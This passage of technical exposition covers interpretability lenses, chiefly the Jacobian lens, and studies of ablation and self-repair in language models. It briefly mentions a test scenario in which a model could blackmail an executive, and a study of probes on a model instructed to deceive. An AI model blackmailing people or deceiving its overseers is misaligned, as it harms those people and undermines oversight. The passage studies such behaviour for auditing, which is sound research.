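Here u(a) is again the unembedding vector of token a. The method assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. Because layers only add to the stream, this is a fair assumption for the last few layers. In earlier layers it often fails, and the list fills with fragments unrelated to the text.

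Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, proposes that the vectors attention copies stay in directions the unembedding doesn't read because attention averages vectors from different positions, which would blur together those positions' predictions if the vectors carried them. In 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small, the outputs of attention lay at 75 to 96 degrees to the final logits at every layer. Near-right angles are common in a space with so many dimensions, so Oskin tested whether these ones matter. Turning the copied vectors by 10 degrees towards the output directions damaged the model's predictions 64 times as much as turning them by 10 degrees at random. The difference almost vanished when each position kept its own turned vector instead of averaging it with those of other positions.

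In the same models, the eventual prediction ranked first from layer 9.2 onward on average, and at 39 per cent of positions only at the last layer. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to the last words of about 3,000 sentences and found that the timing differs between models. The probability of words that people had suggested rose gradually from layer to layer in Pythia-160M, but jumped between the last two layers in GPT-2. A token's absence from a logit-lens list is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent from the stream.

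The tuned lens, from 2023, tries to correct for the change of directions. As Lombardo and colleagues write it, each layer gets its own matrix A and its own constant vector b:

z(a) = u(a) · norm(hₗ + Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Training adjusts A and b to bring the resulting distribution as close as possible to the one the model produces at its last layer. With both set to zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, it predicts that output better than the logit lens does. This makes it useful for finding how early the answer can be predicted from a layer's contents, but a successful prediction doesn't mean the model has already computed the answer by that layer.

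### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which presents a lens based on cause and effect instead of prediction. They asked how the final vector changes when the middle vector, hₗ, changes very slightly. A small increase in any one entry of hₗ changes every entry of the final vector by some amount. The Jacobian is the table of all these rates of change, with one row for each entry of the final vector and one column for each entry of hₗ.

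A change at position t also affects later positions, because attention copies information forward. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, therefore uses an average:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)

The average runs over many texts, over every position t in them, and over every position t′ from t onwards. The default version used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. The lens then treats this one matrix as a replacement for all the remaining layers:

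z(a) = u(a) · norm(Jₗhₗ)

If Jₗ were the identity matrix, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens. The J-lens assumes that the effects of small changes scale up in proportion, and that an average over many texts is a good approximation for the text at hand. It uses an average to keep the model's general tendency to say a word, because the Jacobian on a single text also reflects whatever that text requires the model to do with the concept.

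Each token also has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector, which is Jₗᵀu(a). The dot product of this vector with the stream is the token's score, apart from the normalisation. Researchers can change the stream along these directions as well as read it. When the group told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the answer. Swapping the soccer and rugby components of the stream made the model answer "Rugby".

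Including later positions matters. In Anthropic's tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position were only slightly better than the logit lens. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves what it has stored about Jordan at the token "Jordan", before the text mentions a sport. The stream there holds basketball, Chicago and probably much else. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next token after "Jordan", so a lens that looks only one token ahead is unlikely to rank it highly, but the word is quite likely to come up within the next few sentences.

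### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

One question had the intermediate steps "color" and "Mars" and the answer "red". The J-lens showed all three in that order across successive layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the network onwards. It also listed "Mars" at some layers, but below its predictions of the output.

For example, suppose that a middle layer's direction for Mars has a strength of 0 in most texts and 1 in a few, and that neurons in later layers add "red" whenever the strength is above one half. Someone fitting a straight line to these data would get a slope of 1 and conclude that the Mars direction predicts "red" perfectly. This is true only because of a computation that hasn't happened yet at the middle layer. A small change to the strength, from 0 to 0.01 or from 1 to 0.99, doesn't cross the threshold and doesn't affect "red". The rate of change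 is zero in every text, and its average is also zero, so the J-lens captures only what later layers pass on without such a switch, such as the Mars direction's own tendency to produce the word "Mars".

The example depends on the strengths being all-or-nothing. If they followed a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), some would fall close to one half, where a tiny change would flip the result. For Gaussian data, the average rate of change equals the slope of the best-fitting line, a result known as Stein's lemma. Real activations are far from Gaussian because most concepts are absent from most texts, so the two kinds of lens can give different results.

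The constant vector b causes a different problem. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing, so without b the tuned lens gave nearly the same output as the logit lens. Because b is the same for every text, the tuned lens's better predictions at these layers came from a fixed bias toward some tokens, not from information in the stream.

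This complicates a result from Lombardo and colleagues, who trained tuned lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. At the first layer, the tuned lens's top token already matched the model's eventual prediction at a fifth to a third of positions, compared with about 1 per cent for the logit lens. They conclude that the early layers place a set of candidates in the stream in superposition, and that later layers select among them. Always guessing the same token would be right less than a fifth of the time, so it can't explain all of the tuned lens's matches. But the current token might explain much of the rest, because many tokens have a usual successor. A tuned lens could therefore succeed at early layers even if the model had no list of candidates there.

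To compare the lenses, the Anthropic group wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that is neither in the text nor the next token. One set had misspelled words, and another had passages that suggest a concept without naming it. The J-lens recovered more of these concepts than the other two lenses on every set, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two of them. The tuned lens found almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. On questions with several steps, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept also changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction.

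Through most of the network, however, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. A high J-lens score means that the stream contains something that tends, over many texts, to make the model output a word at some point, but that word isn't necessarily more likely than others to come next.

### Early, middle and late layers

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues applied the J-lens at 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them by percentage of depth. Three ranges stood out:

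| Depth | What the J-lens shows |
|---|---|
| Up to about 38 per cent | Mostly noise |
| About 38 to 92 per cent | Topics, intermediate results and descriptions of the task, often the same ones at neighbouring positions |
| After about 92 per cent | The token about to come next |

Several measurements changed at roughly the same depths. Before the middle layers, no small group of tokens stood out from the rest of the vocabulary. In the middle layers, the top token often stayed the same from one position to the next, far more than it would have if the positions had been shuffled. In the last few layers, the top token changed more between positions and increasingly matched the model's actual prediction.

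One experiment shows what the middle and late layers hold at a single token position. The researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The model's vocabulary splits "crookedly" into pieces, so after "ook" the next token has to be "edly". At that position, "orange" was the top J-lens token over a range of layers, sometimes with "lemon" not far below. The lens also showed "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking" at other layers. In the final layers "edly" took over, and the model copied the sentence correctly. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, the J-lens tokens changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" with increasing depth.

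Neither the oranges nor the sevens showed up in the next-token distribution. Both concepts were present in the stream but did little to favor any of the likely tokens at that point over the others.

The instruction to keep citrus fruit in mind only partly explains why the model did so. In follow-up tests, naming a concept somewhere in the prompt made it appear in the J-lens on most trials, and asking the model to focus on it raised that rate only slightly. The concept appeared about as often when the model was told not to think about it as when the prompt merely mentioned it. Calling the concept irrelevant to the task made it appear much less often than a mere mention did. If the prompt didn't mention the concept, it almost never appeared.

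The boundaries at 38 and 92 per cent come from one model and one method. Lombardo and colleagues also divide the network into three phases, according to how the directions their tuned lenses rely on change from layer to layer. On average, these phases take up about 20, 59 and 21 per cent of the depth. In deeper models, the middle phase grows roughly in proportion to depth, while the first and last take up nearly the same number of layers as in shallower models. If the J-lens ranges behave similarly, their boundaries will fall at different percentages in models of different depth. Nanda repeated the comparison of layers on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and found four or five overlapping bands, less distinct than Anthropic's.

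The J-lens's readings are least certain in the early layers. Either the first third of the network holds little that corresponds to a word, or the J-lens can't read what is there, because its matrix has to stand in for more layers the earlier it starts. The Anthropic group left the question open. Results from a later variant, the R-lens, suggest that the J-lens is at least partly responsible, and that much of the apparent noise in the early layers may be content it misreads. The R-lens changes only how the rates of change are calculated, for example by treating the normalisation scale as a constant, which stops some errors from building up over many layers. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the token "sushi" by layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only at layer 14. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models tested, but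 in the larger ones it found more of the intermediate concepts, especially in the first half of the layers. In most of the models, removing the R-lens's directions also reduced the accuracy of the answers more than removing the J-lens's did.

### How many concepts at once

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, so there are more of these vectors than dimensions in the stream. Together they can reproduce any activation, so asking which activations they span would be meaningless. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define J-space as the set of vectors that are weighted sums of a small number of J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. Any activation then splits into the nearest point in J-space and a remainder.

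To estimate how many J-lens vectors are active at once, the researchers added them one by one to a reconstruction of the activations, and stopped when the next one improved it no more than a vector from a random set would. The typical count was close to zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 in the middle layers. These vectors explained at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations beyond what random vectors explained. Similarly, only a small share of sparse-autoencoder features pointed in J-space directions, and the rest mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping.

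A small share of the variance can still strongly affect the output. For each of many concepts, the researchers computed a vector from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, then split it into a part inside J-space and a part outside. The inside part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They then ran swaps like the soccer-and-rugby one with each part scaled to the same size. Swapping the inside part brought the substituted word into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside part. This test concerns words that the model has been asked to report. In ordinary text, by contrast, suppressing the leading J-space directions leaves most next-token predictions unchanged.

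The 25 active vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate concepts, since "orange", "lemon" and "fruit" may all be part of one thought about citrus. To estimate the number of concepts more accurately, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words separated by commas. At each comma, they counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 J-lens tokens at any layer in the middle range.

When the words in the list were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any comma. This number didn't rise as the list went on, because new words replaced older ones. Only one or two words were present at any single layer, so the model can hold several unrelated words at one position partly by holding them at different layers.

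Lists from a single category gave a very different result. After the one word "shark", the J-lens already showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Within a few words, it showed nearly all 80 members of the category, including those the model hadn't read yet. The model can't have remembered words it hadn't seen, so the researchers interpret this as the model representing the category itself, with the lens showing its members because they are the closest available words. The count can get close to 80 only by combining several layers, since each layer contributes at most its top 25 tokens.

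When colours followed eight animals, a single colour displaced most of the animals. Words stayed in the list long after the model had read them if the category didn't change, so a change of subject cleared them, not simply the passing of time.

Dehaene and Naccache conclude that J-space holds many tokens but few coherent ideas, typically one or two per layer and about six in all. They were at first surprised that Anthropic's figure was as high as 25, since people can usually hold only three or four items in working memory.

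This limit may come from how the model selects what enters the middle layers at each position, which nobody has worked out yet, or from the J-lens missing words with weaker representations. It probably isn't caused by a lack of room in the vector, since six unrelated words would fit easily by the earlier calculation with random directions. A word that has dropped out of the list is still represented at its own position, where attention can retrieve it if it is relevant to a later token.

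The limit also seems to depend on the task. When told to think about two concepts while copying a sentence, the model could represent both at the same token. It had more trouble working through multi-step arithmetic while also representing an unrelated concept.

### Words that could be either of two things

The middle layers might represent an ambiguous word as a blend of its possible meanings, or they might settle on one. To find out, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues created words that were ambiguous to an exact degree. They took the embeddings of two countries, A and B, and replaced the country in a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a mixture:

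(1 − α) · e(B) + α · e(A)

The model receives country B when α is 0, country A when α is 1, and a vector that corresponds to no token when α is in between. The experiment used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. At every layer, it measured how far the activation had moved along the straight line from its value for pure B to its value for pure A.

In the early layers, this distance rose smoothly with α, so a 30 per cent mixture produced an activation roughly 30 per cent of the way along. From about 38 per cent of the network's depth, the activation instead stayed close to one end or the other and switched abruptly at some value of α. Even for the most ambiguous mixtures, the results from different sentences formed two groups, one near each country.

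This measurement doesn't involve a lens, so it is the best evidence that something in the model changes at about that depth. The J-lens gave a matching result. It began to show the country a few layers into the network for unmixed inputs, but only by about 38 per cent of the way through for the most ambiguous ones. Dehaene and Naccache's theory of conscious access in humans predicts a sudden switch of this kind, and an early draft of their review had listed its absence as a gap in Anthropic's case.

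This resembles the weekday result, in which a sentence that left the day uncertain produced a weaker representation of one day rather than a point between two. In both cases the model seems to represent one identity at a time. But mixed embeddings never occur in real text, and the experiment doesn't show what happens with an ordinary word that has two senses, such as "bank". It also concerns how the model represents what it has read, rather than what it predicts next. A model that represents only one country can still give similar probabilities to several continuations.

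### Results in other models

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 short texts. The lens needs little data. In Anthropic's tests, a J-lens built from ten texts already gave better results than the logit or tuned lens.

Exchanging J-lens vectors had a weak effect on what Qwen reported, and asking it to hold a concept in mind had a moderate effect. The prompts with misspelled words worked as they had in Claude, and so did those in other languages, where the lens recovered an English word for an intermediate concept. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is less capable. On factual questions with two steps, exchanging the intermediate concept worked, but exchanging the answer directly always worked better, so the test couldn't show that Qwen had used the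 intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and contained pairs, like France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related.

Nanda is nevertheless convinced by the main claim that models keep intermediate results in the stream in a form that many later components can use, and that the J-lens gives partial access to them. Nanda is less sure about the finer details, such as the layer ranges, and expects the lens to miss some things and produce false positives. Nanda sees the lens as a good way to generate hypotheses about what a model is doing, which other methods then have to confirm. The Anthropic group also reports that it cannot make sense of the top tokens at some positions.

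The J-lens did worse in a test on GPT-2 small, where it was less accurate than the logit lens at recovering the model's own next token at all 11 layers tested. It was also less accurate for the five tokens after that, and fitting it on more text made no real difference. The results for GPT-2 medium were almost the same.

The failure on the next token is unsurprising, because the J-lens was also the worst predictor of Sonnet 4.5's output. The failure on later tokens is harder to dismiss, since the J-lens takes later positions into account and should have had an advantage there. But the test didn't include prompts with a known intermediate concept, the kind of concept the lens is meant to find. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and a model with a few hundred million parameters may do little reasoning through intermediate concepts in its middle layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and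 colleagues studied only large models and don't know how the effect depends on size. For now, the evidence for a distinct set of word-like concepts in the middle layers comes mostly from Claude, with partial support from Qwen.

### Concepts that aren't single tokens

The J-lens can name a concept only if the vocabulary has a single token for it. In a test scenario where a model had the chance to blackmail an executive, the lens showed "black", the first piece of "blackmail", and a reader had to guess the rest. Similarly, the lens showed "phot" for photosynthesis. The lens also gives an unordered list of concepts, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could mean that the model has worked out how many legs a spider has, or only that all three concepts are present.

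The model's vocabulary therefore partly determines what a lens can reveal. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase. Nanda and colleagues noticed that several of these, with meanings like "what does this mean" and "this sentence", ranked high after lines that could belong to more than one kind of text. After "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, these tokens appeared first, and "song" or "poem" appeared a little later. Steering against these tokens made Qwen miss puns and rhymes more often, though removing their directions had little effect. Nanda describes the finding as preliminary. If later work confirms it, a lens may miss similar concepts when the vocabulary is English, because no single token stands for them.

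Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried two ways around the restriction. One, the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, they had Claude write short passages that stop just before the word would appear, then averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. Subtracting the average for other words, and correcting for directions in which activations vary a lot anyway, gives a vector for that word. This lens read "blackmail" correctly. Using its vectors to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in the model's activations, during a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". J-lens vectors for the first pieces of the two names couldn't do this. But the template lens learns from what is about to come next, much as the tuned lens does, and it sometimes skips ahead to the answer in the same way.

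The oracle lens produces short phrases. A language model proposes several phrases for an activation, and a second model converts each one into a vector like those of the template lens. Training rewards the first model when a weighted sum of these vectors comes close to the original activation. On a question involving a painkiller overdose, the lens gave "this dosage be toxic and" before the model had begun its reply. On average, the phrases explained 31 per cent of the variance after rescaling to give all directions equal weight. At most positions they resembled upcoming text. At full stops, line breaks and similar boundaries, they more often commented on the situation, even though the model's own continuations there contained no such comments.

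Natural language autoencoders, which date from May 2026, use one model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The two models train together, and a description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The description doesn't have to correspond to a sum of known directions, so it can use full sentences and express relations between concepts that a list of tokens can't. It also accounts for much more of the activation than the oracle lens does. However, the two models can develop habits of their own. A description may include invented details that happen to help the second model, and a reader can't easily tell these from what the activation contains. The oracle lens reduces this risk by training the second model beforehand and then keeping it fixed.

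Both methods also take much more compute than the J-lens, which needs only one matrix multiplication per layer once its matrix has been computed. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore regard the J-lens as a complement to methods that produce free text, and a useful but incomplete tool for auditing models. It might not clearly show a plan whose main concept has no single-token name, or behaviour that training has made automatic.

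## When a represented concept affects the next token and when it does not

Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while keeping citrus fruit in mind. "Orange" was represented in its residual stream, but it still copied the sentence correctly. Finding a concept in the residual stream is therefore not enough to show that the concept affects the next token.

### Four claims about a concept

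The weakest claim about a represented concept is that a probe or lens can decode it from the vector. A stronger claim is that the concept's direction aligns with certain tokens and so directly raises their logits relative to others. A still stronger claim is that changing the concept changes the output. The strongest is that the output depends on the concept at its ordinary strength, so that the next-token probabilities on an unaltered text would be different without it.

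Evidence that a feature represents a concept doesn't establish that its direction directly favours tokens related to that concept. For example, *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) describes a forest-related sparse-autoencoder feature from the start of GPT-2 small. The tokens its direction favours most are a jumble including "resil", "stru" and "gie". Words such as "forestry" and "deforestation" rank highest only when the calculation includes what later layers do with the feature.

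A direction can also align with the right tokens without visibly affecting the prediction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features that are active when a model has to name the colour of grass in one word. Both respond to the word "green" and directly promote green-related tokens. Inhibiting one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other does not change it.

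Changing a concept can change the output even if the original output didn't depend on that concept. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper on the J-lens, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that they might have implanted a thought in its activations, then started its reply with a claim to have detected one. The most likely next word was "elephant". When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message, the model named lightning instead, even though "elephant" hadn't depended on lightning. The added vector didn't make the model say "lightning" earlier in its reply, so a claim that a direction changes the output applies only to a particular position in a particular text.

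A concept can also affect the output without favouring any fixed set of tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) calls a feature "value-like" if it carries similar information in every context, and "pointer-like" if it instead performs the same function in every context, such as copying from an earlier sequence. A copying feature might make "seven" more likely in one text and "blue" more likely in another, so a list of the tokens it favours on average would look random.

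In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that best match a probe for truth are also the ones that most affect the model's answer. They used a linear probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to deceive and had to answer "True" or "False". They split the layer-20 activations into 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features and ranked these by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how much a small change in its strength would change the difference between the "True" and "False" logits. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though that is more than the two or three expected by chance.

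Removing 16 features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. Yet the probe-only features changed the probe's output about five times as much as the shared ones did. Part of the difference in flipped answers arises because the answer ranking selects features for their effect on that same answer. The difference also narrowed, to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent, when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Still, the features that best explain the probe's output contribute little to the model's answer.

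How strongly a represented concept affects the next token also differs between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear methods could recover the relation between a concept and its broader category in all four models tested, but in Qwen3 14B the directions found this way had only a weak effect on the predicted words.

### A Spanish passage and the word "Spanish"

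The J-lens researchers also tested whether one concept can affect some outputs and not others. They gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named, and followed each with different tasks. During the question, they exchanged the J-lens components for the passage's language and another language. For a Spanish passage and a swap with French, the results were:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
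|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, answers to the first three kinds of question changed to match the swap on nearly every trial, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. The language's name appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all five tasks, so the tasks could not be distinguished using the lens alone.

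To continue a passage in Spanish, the model must make thousands of Spanish tokens more likely. It still did so after the swap, so most of this effect must have come from something other than the component named "Spanish" at the swapped positions. But the swap covered only the tokens of the question, and attention could still bring information from the passage itself. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a word-like representation of Spanish within the passage helps keep the continuation in Spanish.

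In a related test, the model read the same text after two questions. One asked for the next word, which had to be an adjective, and the model answered "unacceptable". The other asked which part of speech would come next. "Adjective" appeared in the J-lens at several positions when the model had to name the part of speech, and at none when it only had to supply the word, though it had evidently used the sentence's grammar in both cases.

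Line length gives a similar result. Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks depend on its curved representation of the character count. To test whether such a count passes through J-space, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven passages with fixed-width lines. When the model continued a passage, it broke the lines at about the right place, but the J-lens showed essentially no numbers. In one example, when asked for the length of a line, the model answered "46" and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When asked only for the first letter of that number, it answered "F" and numbers appeared at still more positions.

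They then swapped every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties, this time at all positions. The answers changed to "65" and "S", but the line breaks did not move. The unchanged line breaks are little evidence by themselves, because swapping two components that are both almost absent hardly changes the vector. It is more informative that the model wrapped its lines correctly without any number appearing in the lens. The model had the count in some form and used it to decide between a line break and another word, but it only put the count into a form the J-lens can read when a question required it.

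J-space matters much more when the model must work out an unstated fact and then use it. For the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the represented concept "spider" with "ant" changed the most likely answer from 8 to 6. To test whether the effect was specific to J-space, the researchers took 90 such questions and estimated a vector for each unstated fact without using the lens. They split each vector into a part inside J-space, which held roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and a part outside. Swapping the inside part produced the substituted answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. The outside part's rate fell to 6 per cent when they held the relevant J-space components at their original values, so most of its effect had passed through J-space in later layers.

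### Removing the leading J-space directions

All these experiments exchange one or two concepts at a time. To find out what J-space does more generally, the researchers deleted the residual stream's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors, at every position and over a range of layers. They spared the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to disrupt intermediate reasoning without removing the words the model was about to produce. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

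Of fourteen tasks, five were almost unaffected even by the heavy version: answering multiple-choice exam questions, picking the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether a sentence is acceptable English. On seven others, the model's performance fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with nothing removed: decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, two-step reasoning, translating and writing sonnets. The remaining two tasks used the same mathematics problems, one with written working and one without. The model did much better when it could write out the steps, presumably because it could read intermediate results from the text instead of holding them in the stream.

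The tasks the model could still do mostly let it choose or copy an answer, while those it failed required it to produce something the text didn't contain. Errors can also build up over long answers, which might explain some of the damage to sonnets and summaries, but this can't explain the failures on trivia and two-step questions, which need only a word or two.

At most positions in ordinary documents, the ablation changed the next-token prediction far less than it did on the two-step questions. Where it had a larger effect, the prediction depended on something the model had inferred from the wider text, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model still produced fluent text there, but with a word that would fit many texts of that kind.

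Most positions changed little for several reasons. Grammar, the rest of a half-finished word and the immediate phrase often determine the next token, and the sparse-autoencoder features outside J-space mainly represent this sort of information. The ablation also spared the most likely next tokens by design, so it left most of the direct support for them in place. The main measure on ordinary text was whether the top token stayed the same, which can hide changes in the probabilities of lower-ranked tokens.

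Another experiment avoids some of these problems by removing attention heads instead of directions. The researchers identified the 1 per cent of heads in the middle layers that copied J-lens vectors between positions most strongly and faithfully, and set their outputs to zero. At the worst-affected layers, 67 per cent of the tokens in the J-lens top 25 remained there, compared with 86 per cent after removing random heads from the same layers. But the model's top next-token prediction changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

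Much of the influence on the next token in ordinary text therefore comes from components that these lenses do not identify. A list of words from the middle layers may be a good guide to how the model will answer a question about the text without explaining well why it put a comma after "however". The exact share of the influence that comes from these components is unknown, because the J-lens captures word-like representations imperfectly and the ablation removed only ten directions at a time.

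### Self-repair

A small change after an ablation can also mean that later layers made up for the missing component. This is easiest to see in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that in one such model, Ouro, removing the direction of a concept named in the question changed 29 per cent of answers. Removing it only during the second loop changed no answers, because later loops rebuilt the concept. When the ablation covered ten directions, the later loops couldn't restore everything, so removing a single direction had understated what the second loop carried.

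Ordinary transformers also compensate for the removal of a layer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured two effects of each layer on the logit of the most likely token, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 prompts about facts. The direct effect holds everything else fixed, while the total effect includes the response of all later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. Without compensation, it should be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of input.

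Researchers recorded every layer's direct contribution to Chinchilla's next-token logits before and after an ablation. In two examples, removing one attention layer caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more to the same token. Late MLPs, which had been lowering the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Chinchilla had these backups even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. An earlier explanation was that models learn such backups from dropout.

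Because of self-repair, the effects of removing components one at a time may not add up to the effect of removing them together. Suppose a head adds 2 to a token's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 1. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting 1, so the logit falls by only 1. Removing only the neuron raises the logit by 1. These two effects add up to zero, yet removing both lowers the logit by 1. Now suppose the second component is instead a spare head that adds 2 only when the first head is missing. Removing either head alone has no effect on the logit, but removing both lowers it by 2.

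GPT-2 small has backup attention heads that become more important when the primary heads are removed. In sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", three primary heads copy the name "Mary" to the end, and earlier work had identified eight backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to recover these backups by ranking all the heads other than the primary ones. Ranking them by the damage from removing each one alone was little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.60. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the primary heads were removed gave an AUC of 0.94.

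Self-repair is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary training text and found self-repair in many later layers of different models. The effect was noisy and varied in size from head to head. A small set of MLP neurons accounted for some of it.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides the compensation into three parts: some components contribute more to the correct token, heads that normally suppress the leading candidate have less to suppress, and the final normalisation scale changes. When the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, the compensation came to 0.97 logits, including 0.51 from components contributing more to the correct token. Compensation also occurred when they stored a smaller model's retrieval heads at low numerical precision, which degrades the heads without switching them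 off. Compensation is therefore not just a reaction to the unnatural state created by zeroing a component.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like a spare switching on is a counterweight that was active all along. They had four models judge statements as true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the model's total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers varied their signal by degrees and measured how much each of 81 later components supported the correct verdict. They fitted a straight line to each component:

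E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the core neurons have their normal signal, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is the component's support for the verdict when the core's signal is absent, and γ is its response to that signal. For example, a hypothetical component with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 in the normal model and +1 when the core's signal is absent. Someone who measured only these two points might conclude that the component had switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it to compensate for the lost signal, even though own and γ had not changed.

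A true spare would stay flat until the signal fell below some level and then rise. For 68 of the 81 components, the line had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative, as expected of a counterweight. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at two others well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the method could test in the name-copying task followed the same law, all as counterweights. Changes in normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation the researchers checked.

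This account is consistent with the large backup response in GPT-2 XL. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* counts any net increase from the remaining components as backup, which would include the increase when a component that opposes the signal starts to oppose it less. But Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 components because those components write words related to truth or falsehood, and they claim the law only for changes up to a full reversal of the signal. It is not yet known whether the law covers most self-repair in ordinary text.

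Ablating a concept can have little effect on the next-token prediction either because the concept contributed little or because it contributed a lot while other components counteracted it. To tell which, researchers need to measure the later components too, ideally with the concept at more than one strength.

### Predicting which features change the output

The two "green" features looked the same when compared in the usual ways, by the texts that activate them and the tokens they directly favour. Anthropic found that they differ in the later features they feed. The one whose inhibition had no effect mostly feeds features for the numerical colour codes used in computing. The other feeds features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The first feature should therefore matter when the model is asked for a colour code, and it does. The model answered 00FF00 when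 asked for the code for green, and inhibiting the feature changed the answer to 0000FF, the code for blue.

A wider test used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group changing the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in each group, and its rankings were scored on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activate each feature, 0.446 when also given the tokens each feature directly favours, and 0.381 when given the later features instead of those tokens. With all three, it scored 0.355. In this small test, the directly favoured tokens helped little in predicting a feature's effect, and even the best score was far from reliable.

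Query Lens calculates the effect of later layers explicitly. Let v be a feature's direction and U the unembedding, and suppose that only two blocks, each an attention or MLP step, remain after the feature. For a small change in the feature's strength, J₁ and J₂ describe how each block's output responds to a change in its input. Leaving out normalisation, the change in the logits is proportional to

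U·(v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v)

The logit lens keeps only the first term, v, which is the direct effect. The next two terms are each block's response to the feature, and the last is the second block's response to the first block's response. Query Lens keeps all four terms and computes the responses on a particular input, unlike the J-lens, which averages over many texts.

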